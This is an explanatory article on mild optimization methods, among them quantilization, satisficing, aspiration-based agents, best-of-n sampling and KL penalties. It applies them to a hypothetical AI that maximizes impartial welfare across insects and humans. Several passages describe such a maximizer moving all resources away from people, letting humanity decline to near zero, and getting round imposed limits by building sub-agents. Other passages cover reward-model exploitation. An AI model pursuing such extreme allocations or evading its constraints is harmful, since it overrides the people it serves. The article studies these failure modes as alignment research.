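# Mild optimization and quantilization for AI systems with impartial welfare objectives

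## Why maximizing impartial welfare leads to extreme allocations

Mild optimization is a family of artificial intelligence (AI) designs in which a system pursues its goal without searching for the highest-scoring option. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the better-scoring part of a reference list of actions. AI safety researchers proposed such designs because a powerful system that maximizes a goal can produce an outcome nobody had in mind when writing the goal. The usual examples involve toy goals, like making paperclips, but the worry also applies to a goal that many philosophers take seriously, which is to maximize the total welfare of everyone who has any.

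An impartial welfare objective adds up the welfare of all sentient beings, meaning those that can have experiences that feel good or bad to them (valenced experiences). It gives equal weight to equal welfare, whatever the species, so if a dog and a person suffer equally, their suffering counts equally. A dog's whole life need not count for as much as a person's, though, because one creature may be able to feel more than another, or for longer. A being's moral weight is a number for how much its welfare counts in the total, relative to a human's, so a thousand animals, each with a moral weight of one thousandth, together count for as much as one person.

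The problem begins with insects and other very numerous small invertebrates that may be sentient. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review later published in *Ethics*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) combine two premises. The moral premise, common among classical utilitarians and some others, is that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for valenced experience. The scientific premise, which they call "not unreasonable", is that many insects have at least one millionth of an average human's capacity for such experience. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive.

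Multiplying the two figures gives the insects a weight equal to 10¹³, or ten trillion, humans. There are about 8 billion humans, so the insects outweigh them 1,250 to 1, and humanity's share of the total is 0.08 percent. A policy that made the average insect's life a tenth of one percent better would add more to the total than the combined welfare of every living person. This is an example of numerical swamping, in which a group is so large that its total welfare decides nearly every choice.

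The result holds even when the inputs are quite uncertain. Humans would outweigh insects in total only if an insect's moral weight were below 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than a billionth of a human's. Doubt about whether insects feel anything weakens the result only a little. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a citizens' panel that seats each species in proportion to its population, its degree of sentience and the likelihood that it is sentient at all. Even if insects had only a 10 percent chance of being sentient, they would get about a hundred representatives for every human one.

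### What a fixed budget buys

Head counts show how much welfare is at stake among the creatures that exist today. But to predict how an AI would divide up the land, energy and materials it controls, we need to know how much welfare each unit of these resources produces when used for different kinds of beings.

Suppose an insect has a moral weight of 10⁻⁶, as above, and needs 10⁻⁷ of the resources that a human needs, a resource figure chosen for easy arithmetic. The resources that support one person would then support ten million insects. At a weight of one millionth each, those insects would count as much as ten people, so spending the resources on insects would yield ten times as much welfare.

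Let x be the share of the budget that goes to insects, and set total welfare at 1 when everything goes to humans. The humans contribute 1 − x and the insects contribute 10x, so the total is

(1 − x) + 10x = 1 + 9x.

The total is 1 at x = 0, 5.5 at an even split, and 10 at x = 1. Each percentage point moved to insects adds the same 0.09, so the total keeps rising until insects receive everything. A system that maximizes this total therefore chooses an extreme allocation, a division of resources that gives nearly everything to one kind of being.

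The formula does not include the number of existing insects, 10¹⁹, so the answer would be the same if only a thousand existed, provided the system could breed more. Swamping can also occur without this particular extreme. Suppose an insect needed 10⁻⁵ of a human's resources instead of 10⁻⁷. The insects now alive would still outweigh humanity by 1,250 to 1, but a unit of resources would yield only a tenth as much welfare when spent on insects as when spent on people, so the best division of a new budget would give insects nothing.

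The allocation that maximizes welfare depends on k, the ratio of an animal's moral weight to its resource need. Total welfare is 1 + (k − 1)x, which is a straight line in x, so its highest point is at one end or the other. The following results hold the insect's resource need at 10⁻⁷ and vary only its moral weight.

| Insect's moral weight | Ratio k | Total welfare | Best share for insects |
|---|---|---|---|
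| 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5x | 0 |
| 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.99 | 1 − 0.01x | 0 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 1 | any |
| 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 | 1 + 0.01x | 1 |
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ (the running example) | 10 | 1 + 9x | 1 |

The optimal share of resources for insects jumps from nothing to everything as the weight passes the resource need. Between the second row and the fourth, the estimate of what an insect feels changes by about 2 percent, which is far less than anyone could measure, yet this moves all the resources to insects. At k = 1.01, a maximizer gives insects everything even though this is only 1 percent better than giving them nothing.

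A system that maximizes expected welfare does not hedge when it is uncertain. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that insects have a weight of 10⁻⁶ and an 80 percent chance that they feel nothing. The expected weight is 2 × 10⁻⁷, so k is 2 and expected welfare is 1 + x. The best choice is still x = 1, even though it has an 80 percent chance of leaving a world with no welfare.

The straight line holds only if the billionth insect habitat takes as many resources to run as the first, and supporting each person takes the same resources however few people remain. Real returns probably diminish, which moves the optimum away from the edge by an amount that depends on how sharply they diminish. If welfare grew only with the square root of the resources spent on each group, so that the total was √(1 − x) + 10√x, the best share for insects would be 100/101. This is no longer a corner solution, but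 it still leaves humans only about 1 percent.

It also matters whether insect welfare is positive or negative. Many insects have enormous numbers of young, most of which die almost at once, and their lives may on balance be bad. In that case k is negative and the system puts no resources into breeding insects. The swamping figures still hold, since they depend on the size of the insect total and not on its sign. The system would then aim above all to reduce the number of insects, or to remake their lives, almost regardless of the harm to people.

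### Ants, smaller things, and minds made to order

In a thought experiment from the AI alignment literature, a superintelligent AI gives every ant the same moral weight as a person. Earth has around 20 quadrillion ants, about 2.5 million for each human, so human interests count for almost nothing in the total. The AI turns to providing food, healthcare and retirement care for ants, using machines small enough to deliver them. But matter, land and sunlight are finite, and the resources that keep one person comfortable could keep millions of ants comfortable. The AI therefore lets the human population decline humanely to zero, or to a breeding stock of a hundred or so if a rule forbids extinction. The same reasoning soon leads it to replace the ants with something even smaller.

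Giving every ant equal weight is a much stronger assumption than counting its experience as a millionth of a human's, and it makes the first half of the argument easy. The second half, in which the best allocation keeps shifting towards smaller creatures, needs a weaker assumption. It requires only that moral weight falls more slowly than resource needs as bodies shrink. Suppose an animal a tenth the size needs a tenth of the resources and has a fifth of the moral weight. Each tenfold reduction in size then doubles the moral weight per unit of resources, and the best creature to fill the world with is the smallest one that feels anything. If the weight instead fell to a twentieth, each reduction would halve this ratio, and the best world would hold a few gigantic minds. Beings of roughly human size would be best only if the ratio peaked near that size, and there is no obvious reason why it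 should.

*The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023, *Ethics, Policy & Environment*) starts from classical utilitarianism, which holds that only pleasure is good in itself, that a world with more total pleasure is better, and that the right act is the one that produces the most. It then adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Two million people with 999,999 units of pleasure each seem better than one million people with a million units each, since everyone is nearly as happy and there is almost twice as much pleasure in total. Repeating this step often enough leads to favouring a vast population in which each person has a single unit, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The reasoning does not require the members of that population to be human. If ants would have more total pleasure than the humans who could exist in their place, utilitarianism favours bringing about the ants,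 all else equal. Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion".

Sebo extends the argument to even smaller beings in what the article calls Pascal's bugging. Microbes and nematodes (microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each) are very unlikely to be sentient and would feel very little if they were. But a large enough number of them can outweigh everything else in expectation, because a small probability multiplied by a large enough population is still a large number. Sebo expects the best future population to have either far more beings that are much smaller or far fewer that are much larger.

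Sebo sees practical reasons to go slowly. People do not know how to give insects good lives, humanity's survival probably matters more for the distant future than any insect policy does today, and for now every realistic option leaves a mixture of large and small animals. Sebo adds that the first of these reasons can change as knowledge and power grow. This qualification is important for AI design because the reasons for going slowly mostly depend on what people cannot yet do. An AI capable enough to manage a planet's resources would learn how to make an insect's life go well, and it might have little further need of humans as stewards.

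Nor would a maximizer have to settle for the animals that evolution happened to produce. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, takes an example from a novel by Ned Beauman, in which a character breeds gnats for bliss. The adult yayfly has no mouth and no gut, cannot look for food or avoid predators, and spends its few hours of life in intense joy. Schwitzgebel supposes that there is one chance in a thousand that such flies are sentient, that each would have a millionth of the pleasure of a human lifetime, and that a hundred million could hatch every day for what it costs to sustain one person. A human life lasts 100,000 days in this sum, to keep the numbers round. Over that period the insectarium produces 10¹³ flies, worth ten million human lifetimes of pleasure if they feel anything and ten thousand after the discount for doubt. (The essay gives the answer as a thousand,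 a slip that does not affect its point.)

With yayflies added to the budget model, a unit of resources yields 1 unit of welfare if it goes to humans, 10 if it goes to ordinary insects and 10,000 if it goes to yayflies. The yayflies therefore get everything, and humans and ordinary insects get nothing. Under the square-root returns that left humans 1 percent against insects, humans would get about one part in a hundred million against yayflies. Software might do better still. Schwitzgebel mentions hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and Sebo thinks that large solar-powered networks of artificial minds could plausibly hold far more happy beings than any biological population. Insects in the running example therefore stand in for any kind of being that converts resources into welfare more efficiently than others do. With advanced technology, the most efficient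 kind may be one that does not yet exist.

### Edge instantiation

AI safety researchers call the general pattern edge instantiation. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes it as a tendency of the highest-scoring solution to lie at an extreme that the designers did not have in mind. One of its examples comes from a real proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard, who suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces. The ambiguity of the word "smile" is only part of the problem, because an ambiguous instruction could also lead to something ordinary. A system that maximizes the number of smiles would choose the smallest kind that still counts, because it could then make more of them.

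Arbital credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that when a system maximizes some features of a solution, it tends to set every unconstrained feature to an extreme value. An impartial welfare objective constrains only total welfare. Body size, lifespan, the mix of species and the number of humans are free to vary, so the system will set each of them wherever it adds most to the total. This could result in tiny animals, just as maximizing the number of smiles could result in tiny smiles.

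Forbidding only the extreme one has noticed does little good. In another of Arbital's examples, an agent told to fill a cauldron is scored on the amount of water, so it floods the workshop. Its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It stays within the limit by building other agents, which build more agents, which flood the workshop. In the budget model, if spending on insects is banned, everything goes to whatever produces the next most welfare per unit of resources, perhaps mites or software, and if humans must receive at least 1 percent, they receive exactly 1 percent.

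The problem can also stay hidden until the system has more options. An AI that can only advise a charity on which farm reforms to pay for may give sensible, moderate advice because all its options are moderate. If an AI with the same objective controlled land use and could breed new organisms, the best option by that objective would no longer be moderate. Good behaviour with limited options would therefore be weak evidence of how the system would behave with more.

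The argument rests on two premises. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, so intelligence alone does not lead it to do what its designers meant. The second is that human values are complex. According to Arbital, if our values were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring outcome would be exactly what we wanted, however odd it looked beforehand. For most toy goals this premise hardly needs defending, since nobody thinks a universe of paperclips would be good. For impartial welfare, the whole dispute is over this premise, because classical utilitarians hold that total welfare is all that ultimately matters and that the objective therefore leaves nothing out.

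### A mistake in the objective, or a correct answer

Some people therefore see the extreme allocation as proof of an error. They think a world of blissful gnats lacks things that matter, such as knowledge, love, and the continued existence of the people already here, and that an objective that ranks it first has left these out. Schwitzgebel suggests to readers who recoil from the yayflies that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken. Anyone who rejects the insect world can argue in the same way against any set of premises that leads to it.

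Others accept the conclusion. Sebo thinks that utilitarians should, in theory, accept it rather than give up the parts of utilitarianism that produce it. Every moral theory has some implications that seem wrong at first, and there are particular reasons to distrust that reaction here, since people favour their own species, prefer things as they are and cannot picture very large numbers. Sebo also points out that the question of how to treat small groups of large animals and large groups of small ones arises for any theory that includes a duty to help others or to avoid harming them, so rejecting utilitarianism does not avoid it.

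Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong decline to choose between the two responses. They argue only that if certain widely held principles are right, humanity deserves a drastic loss of priority.

Sebo lists maximization, the requirement to produce the best world available, as one of the features of utilitarianism that one could drop to avoid the result. Mild optimization makes a similar change to an AI system. It keeps the welfare total and the moral weights inside it, but limits how hard the system optimizes for that total. People who think the extreme allocation is a mistake will see this limit as a safeguard, while those who think it is correct will see a loss of welfare, which in the running example could be as much as nine tenths of what the resources could have produced.

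### What developers ask of current systems

The AI systems that people use today do not have an impartial welfare objective. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models to fit a long document about character and judgment. This document, *Claude's constitution*, is written mainly for the model itself and discusses it in human terms such as virtue and wisdom. The accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that broad principles carry over to new situations better than specific rules do, so the company keeps fixed prohibitions for a few especially high-stakes behaviours. A model trained this way may give animals some weight in its judgment, but it has no welfare total to maximize.

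OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The October 29, 2026 version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human intent is the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the values as a guide for situations that instructions do not cover. Care leaves the most room for animals. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, which could cover a hen or a bee but attaches no moral weight to either.

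OpenAI is more explicit about who decides. *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the October text with its predecessor and regrets the loss of a section headed "love humanity". He also quotes a passage warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", since it would be substituting its own judgment for people's. The model's role is to raise considerations that a person may have missed and to help them reflect. Under that rule, a model could show its user the arithmetic of 1 + 9x, and the user would decide what to do about it.

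## Ways to limit how hard a system optimizes

In the budget model, giving insects a share x of the resources yields a total welfare of 1 + 9x, so a maximizer picks x = 1. Designers can replace maximization with several other rules, which need different inputs and differ considerably in how often they still produce x = 1.

Telling the system to change as little as possible would not limit how hard it optimizes. As Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out, a low-impact system may try as hard as it can to push its impact towards zero, which can have strange results. Suppose insects now get a tenth of the resources, and the designers subtract a penalty of c times any increase in that share. For x above 0.1, the score is then 1 + 9x − c(x − 0.1). If c is 8, the best x is still 1, and if c is 10, the best x is 0.1, but in both cases the system still picks the x with the highest score.

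### A utility that stops rising

One simple idea is to stop counting welfare once there is enough of it. Let utility, the number by which an agent ranks outcomes, take only two values:

U = 1 if total welfare is at least t, and U = 0 otherwise.

With t = 5.5, every x from 0.5 to 1 has a utility of 1, so the system gains nothing by going past an even split. But this is true only if the system is certain what each x will produce.

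An agent whose utility has a maximum may keep optimizing if it cannot be certain it has reached that maximum. Arbital gives the example of an agent with a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 if none is. Its expected utility is the probability that at least one car is pink, so it prefers a probability of 0.9999 to 0.999. A second pink car adds no utility, but it raises that probability because the agent might be mistaken about the first. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes success very slightly more likely, that plan has the highest expected utility. Arbital adds that if for every plan there is a better one that takes one more erg (a tiny unit of energy), the agent will use up all the energy there is.

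The same thing happens with welfare. Suppose the welfare that a given x actually produces is 1 + 9x plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of reaching 5.5 is 50 percent at x = 0.5, 98.8 percent at x = 0.75, 99.98 percent at x = 0.9 and 99.9997 percent at x = 1. The system therefore picks x = 1, taking the last tenth of the resources away from people to raise the probability by less than two hundredths of a percentage point.

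The direction of the push depends on what the system is unsure about. Suppose the threshold is only 0.9, and the system assigns an 80 percent chance to insects feeling nothing. Its best choice is to keep x at 0.1 or below, since people alone will then provide the 0.9. That protects people from losing their resources to insects. But the utility function doesn't specify how certain the 0.9 has to be, so the system might go to great lengths, perhaps at the expense of people's freedom, to make sure nothing could lower human welfare.

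### A threshold on expected utility

A satisficer applies the threshold to expected utility itself. It accepts any action a for which

E[U(a)] ≥ t.

Arbital's pink-car example includes a rule that accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. An agent following this rule may paint one car and stop. It may also do something enormous, because an expected utility of 0.99999999 also meets the threshold.

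In the budget model, with welfare itself as the utility, the condition is 1 + 9x ≥ t, or

x ≥ (t − 1)/9.

A threshold of 1 accepts any share for the insects, a threshold of 5.5 accepts shares from 0.5 to 1, and a threshold of 9.91 accepts only shares of at least 0.99. The threshold therefore sets a minimum share for the insects but no maximum. This makes it an odd safeguard for people, since it rules out only the allocations that give people the most.

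The rule is also incomplete because it does not specify which acceptable action the system takes. If the system picks x uniformly at random between 0.5 and 1, it gives insects more than 99 percent only one time in fifty. If it sorts the options from highest to lowest welfare and takes the first one that passes, it picks x = 1 every time. According to Arbital, at many points in a system's reasoning it is just as easy to take the highest-ranking solution as a random high-ranking one. A plan to build a maximizer can also pass the threshold.

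A more efficient creature gives a maximizer a stronger reason to take resources from people, but it lets a satisficer with a fixed threshold meet its target while taking almost nothing. If yayflies replace ordinary insects, and a unit of resources spent on them yields 10,000 units of welfare, the condition becomes x ≥ 4.5/9,999, so 0.045 percent of the budget is enough. Designers lose this advantage if they define "enough" as a fraction of the best achievable total. A target of 55 percent of 10,000 is 5,500 units, and reaching it again takes about 55 percent of the resources.

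Satisficing can mean something different in work on language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people optimize what matters most to them and ask only that everything else be acceptable. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. If the main objective were total welfare and human welfare could not fall below 0.3, this method would choose x = 0.7, leaving people exactly 0.3 and still maximizing with everything else.

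### Aiming for a range

The designer of an aspiration-based agent chooses a measurable quantity, such as welfare or global mean temperature, and gives the agent a target for its expected value. The agent aims for that target rather than treating more as better.

An agent can easily meet an expected-value target in a terrible way. The post *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the example of an agent tasked with returning the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could toss a coin between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, weighted so that the expected temperature matches the target. In the budget model, a fair coin toss between x = 0 and x = 1 has an expected welfare of exactly 5.5.

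The post's own algorithm tries to avoid this by looking for intermediate actions. Before acting, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after each action. In the post's example, an agent should bring home 2.5 apples on average, and the market sells them in packs of three, with a limit of two packs. If the agent walks, it is sure to reach the market and can bring home 3 to 6 apples. If it takes the bus, it has a two-thirds chance of arriving before closing time, so its expected total can range from 2 to 4. If it stays at home, it gets none.

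The bus's range includes 2.5, so the agent can take the bus. The agent's target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if it reaches the market it aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75 apples. It meets this target on average by buying one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs otherwise. Two thirds of 3.75 is 2.5, as required. The agent could also have mixed an action that overshoots the target with one that undershoots it, walking with probability 5/6 and staying at home with probability 1/6. It would then buy the minimum of three apples whenever it walked. So an aspiration-based agent can still end up at one end of its range when its earlier choices leave no other way to meet the target on average.

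Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several measurements at once. The target becomes a convex set, meaning that any point on a straight line between two acceptable results is also acceptable. The agent starts by finding a few reference policies (complete plans for what to do in every situation), one more than the number of measurements. With two measurements, the expected results of the three policies are the corners of a triangle, which has to overlap the target set. In each situation the agent then takes these steps:

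1. For each corner, it lists the actions whose achievable results lie between the target and that corner.
2. It picks one candidate action freely from everything available, and one from each corner's list.
3. For each candidate, it shifts the target set, and shrinks it if necessary, until the set fits inside what that action can still achieve.
4. It finds probabilities for the candidates such that the average of their shifted sets lies inside the original target. Where several solutions exist, it makes the freely picked candidate as likely as possible.
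5. It draws one candidate with these probabilities, carries it out and remembers that candidate's target set.

The agent then sees what has happened, adjusts the remembered set to fit what is still achievable, and repeats the process. If the free pick would push the results too far in one direction, the candidates from the corner lists bring the average back. If the agent's model of the world is correct and the original target is achievable, the expected totals will fall inside the target.

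Designers can add other safety criteria, such as staying close to what people usually do, to guide the system's choice among adequate actions. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing or minimizing these criteria either, and suggest using them to make some actions more likely than others. They also think choosing at random among adequate actions is useful in itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

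For an impartial welfare objective, the most useful feature is that the agent never combines its measurements into a single number. Suppose human welfare is H = 1 − x, insect welfare is A = 10x, and the target is an H between 0.6 and 0.8 and an A between 2 and 4. Any x from 0.2 to 0.4 meets it. Because the agent never adds H and A, it avoids numerical swamping, in which a vast insect total outweighs the human one. The designers could even measure insect welfare in hectares of good habitat and never assign insects a moral weight. But they would still have to decide how much habitat to target, and that decision settles much of what a moral weight would have settled.

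The target also constrains only averages. Suppose the agent picks x = 0 with 70 percent probability and x = 1 with 30 percent probability. Expected human welfare is 0.7 and expected insect welfare is 3. Both are well inside the target, yet there is a 30 percent chance that people get nothing.

The framework can rule out the gamble by limiting the probability of a bad event. If a measurement is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, its expected value is the event's probability. The designers could add a measurement for the event "human welfare falls below 0.5" and require a probability of at most 0.1 percent. This protects people only against disasters that somebody thought to list, and edge instantiation is a problem because designers overlook some of them.

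### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. The method relies on a base distribution, a reference set of actions with a probability for each. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, a quantilizer selects a random action from the top n percent of this distribution, sorted by expected utility. Designers do not have to list the disasters, but the method assumes that disasters are rare in the base distribution. If the distribution weights each action by how likely a human would be to take it, the quantilizer behaves like a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

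Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a. Rank the actions from best to worst and go down the list until their base probabilities add up to q. The quantilizer's probabilities are

Q(a) = D(a)/q for actions above the cutoff,
Q(a) = whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1 for the action at the cutoff,
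Q(a) = 0 for actions below it.

Suppose human planners would give insects a tenth of the resources (x = 0.1) 90 percent of the time, half (x = 0.5) 9 percent of the time, and everything (x = 1) 1 percent of the time. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps only the top two options, whose base probabilities add up to 0.1. It picks x = 1 with a probability of 10 percent and x = 0.5 with a probability of 90 percent. With q = 0.5, it also keeps part of the most common option's probability, and it picks x = 1, 0.5 and 0.1 with probabilities of 2, 18 and 80 percent.

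No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Each action above the cutoff gets probability D(a)/q. The action at the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is never more than D(a)/q, and actions below it get none. If human planners would choose an extreme allocation once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it at most once in a hundred thousand, and it never chooses an allocation they would never choose. Taylor uses this cap on probability to limit the expected hidden cost of a quantilizer's actions, under certain assumptions.

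At q = 1, the quantilizer keeps the whole list and samples from the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among actions with nonzero base probability. In the illustration, it picks x = 1 every time at q = 0.01.

A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, not the gaps between their scores. This matters a great deal for numerical swamping, because the three options rank the same whether a unit of resources yields 10 units of insect welfare or 10,000, and so the quantilizer's probabilities are also the same. A reversal of the ranking can still change the result. If insects yielded 0.99 units instead of 1.01, x = 0.1 would be the best of the three options and a 0.1-quantilizer would pick it every time. At 1.01, the insects' average share is 55 percent. A tiny change in moral weight still has a large effect here, though a smaller one than on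 a maximizer with a free choice of x.

Quantilizers are fairly easy to approximate with a model that generates plans. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a generative model conditioned on a suitable property, such as a high score. For example, a designer could generate a thousand plans with a model of human planners, rank them by expected welfare, and pick one at random from the best hundred.

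### Methods from language models

Developers of language models already use something similar. In best-of-n sampling, a model produces n answers to the same prompt, a reward model (a second model, trained to predict which answers people would prefer) scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score:

return aᵢ with the largest r(aᵢ), where a₁, …, aₙ are independent draws from the base model.

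The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that best-of-n needs no extra training and works with almost any model. It adds that a larger n also makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out the exact probability of each answer when no two have the same score. Let F(a) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns a with probability

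F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ.

With the three allocations above and n = 10, the probability of x = 1 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. The probability of x = 0.5 is 55.6 percent, and that of x = 0.1 is 34.9 percent.

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The system can return an answer a only if it has drawn a at least once. Each of the n draws produces a with its base probability P(a), so the chance that at least one does is at most n × P(a). The algebra in *BOND* (2024) leads to the same limit, since it writes the best-of-n probability as P(a) times a sum of n terms, none larger than 1. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit as a 0.1-quantilizer.

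Best-of-10 is not equivalent to the quantilizer, because it returns an ordinary answer when all ten draws are ordinary, whereas the quantilizer never returns an answer below its cutoff. In the illustration, average welfare is 5.95 with the quantilizer and about 4.7 with best-of-10, although both allow at most a tenfold increase in any answer's probability. Raising n makes best-of-n more selective but also raises this limit. At n = 100, the probability of x = 1 is already 63 percent.

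*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second setting, a temperature λ. The system still draws n answers, but then picks among them at random, with

Pr(pick aᵢ) = exp(r(aᵢ)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(r(aⱼ)/λ).

As the temperature λ approaches 0, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n. When λ is very large, the scores have little effect and the system behaves like the base model. The n-fold cap holds at every λ because the system returns one of its n draws. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, the soft version is sensitive to the size of the scores, so at a given λ an option scored 10,000 is more likely to be chosen over its rivals than an option scored 10.

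Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose making n random. Their best-of-Poisson method draws one answer plus a random number of further answers, averaging μ, and returns the best. By the same argument as before, no answer can become more than μ + 1 times as likely as in a single draw.

### A penalty on KL divergence

When developers train a language model to score well with a reward model, they usually also penalize it for moving away from the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model π and a base model π₀, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, define it as

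KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The ratio π(a)/π₀(a) is the number of times likelier that training has made a. The divergence is the average of that ratio's logarithm over what the trained model actually does, so it is zero if nothing has changed. Training aims for the largest value of

E[U] − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π has a simple form:

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(U(a)/β) / Z,

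where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained model thus keeps the base model's probabilities but tilts them towards high scores.

Unlike an n-fold cap, which would limit the ratio for every action, the KL penalty limits only an average, so an action with a high enough score can still have a large ratio. For example, with the same three allocations and β = 1, the probability of x = 1 rises from 1 percent to 89 percent.

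The difference is much larger for rare plans with enormous scores. Suppose the base model would propose giving everything to yayflies one time in a billion, for a total score of 10,000. A 0.1-quantilizer or best-of-10 would choose this plan at most one time in a hundred million. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the factor exp(10,000) far outweighs the base probability, so the system chooses yayflies practically every time.

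No value of β in this example would keep the yayfly plan rare while improving noticeably on human planning. Strengthening the penalty to β = 400 still leaves the yayfly plan with a probability of 98.6 percent. At β = 600, the probability falls to 1.7 percent, but the penalty is then so strong that the system hardly distinguishes between the ordinary plans and is close to imitating the base model.

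Some developers instead set a target for the divergence and adjust β to stay near it, which leaves the same gap. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula earlier work had treated as exact. For n = 10, this bound is about 1.40. A system allowed a divergence of 1.40 could use all of it to raise the probability of the yayfly plan from one in a billion to about 8 percent, making the plan some 80 million times as likely.

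Kwa and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for heavy-tailed scores, meaning scores whose extreme values are not exponentially rare. When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score, however high, with arbitrarily small divergence. To prove this, they pick a very high score t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This alone adds roughly c to the average, and the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. It is an open question whether plans for producing welfare have heavy tails, but the jump from 10 for ordinary insects to 10,000 for yayflies suggests that they could.

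This gap is easy to overlook because best-of-n and the KL penalty often behave similarly. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cites a proof that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution as n grows, but notes that the two may differ when n is finite. Soft best-of-n also approaches the tilted distribution as n increases at a fixed temperature, but its cap of n then grows without limit.

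*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies a penalty that can restore a cap. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large ratios more heavily than KL does. The factor by which any answer's probability can increase is then at most roughly the highest possible score divided by β, whereas under a KL penalty it can grow exponentially with the score. But to set this cap at, say, 10, designers have to know the highest score any plan could reach, and under an impartial welfare objective that score depends on creatures nobody has yet designed.

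The table compares the methods by what designers must supply and by what happens to an extreme allocation.

| Method | What designers must supply | Extreme allocations |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 utility with a threshold | Welfare formula, threshold t, probabilities of outcomes | Permits them, and selects them if they make success even slightly likelier |
| Threshold on expected utility | Welfare formula, threshold t, a way to choose among acceptable actions | Permits them |
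| Aspiration-based agent | Separate measurements, a target set, a good model of the world | Excludes them as averages; permits them as gambles unless the target limits their probability |
| Quantilizer | Ranking of actions, base distribution, q | Makes them rare if they are rare in the base distribution: at most 1/q times as likely |
| Best-of-n | Ranking of actions, a base model to sample from, n | Makes them rare if they are rare in the base model: at most n times as likely |
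| Soft best-of-n | Numerical scores, a base model to sample from, n, temperature λ | Makes them rare if they are rare in the base model: at most n times as likely |
| KL penalty | Numerical scores, base model, β | Permits them unless their base probability is zero; a high enough score can make a rare one almost certain |

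## Setting the base distribution and q: a worked allocation

A quantilizer needs a base distribution of plans and a fraction q of them to keep. In the budget model, giving insects a share x of the resources yields a total welfare of 1 + 9x, so we can calculate how much each choice matters.

Suppose the base distribution describes how human planners would divide the budget, and that they would give insects 1 percent on average. The calculation needs a whole distribution and not just an average, so it uses Beta(1, 99), a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1 that is highest at zero and falls away quickly. Nobody has measured how planners would choose, and the curve is an assumption that keeps the algebra short. Under it, the probability that a planner gives insects more than x is

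P(share > x) = (1 − x)⁹⁹.

Half of the plans give insects less than 0.7 percent, one in ten gives them more than 2.3 percent, and one in a million gives them more than 13 percent.

A larger x means more total welfare, so the top fraction q contains the plans with the largest shares for insects. The smallest share that still makes it into this group, c, satisfies (1 − c)⁹⁹ = q, so c = 1 − q^(1/99). Within the group, people keep on average 99 percent of the most they could keep, which is 1 − c. The insects' mean share is therefore

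1 − 0.99 × q^(1/99).

| q | Smallest share in the top fraction | Insects' mean share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the planners) | 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.01 | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.001 | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| Maximizer | – | 100% |

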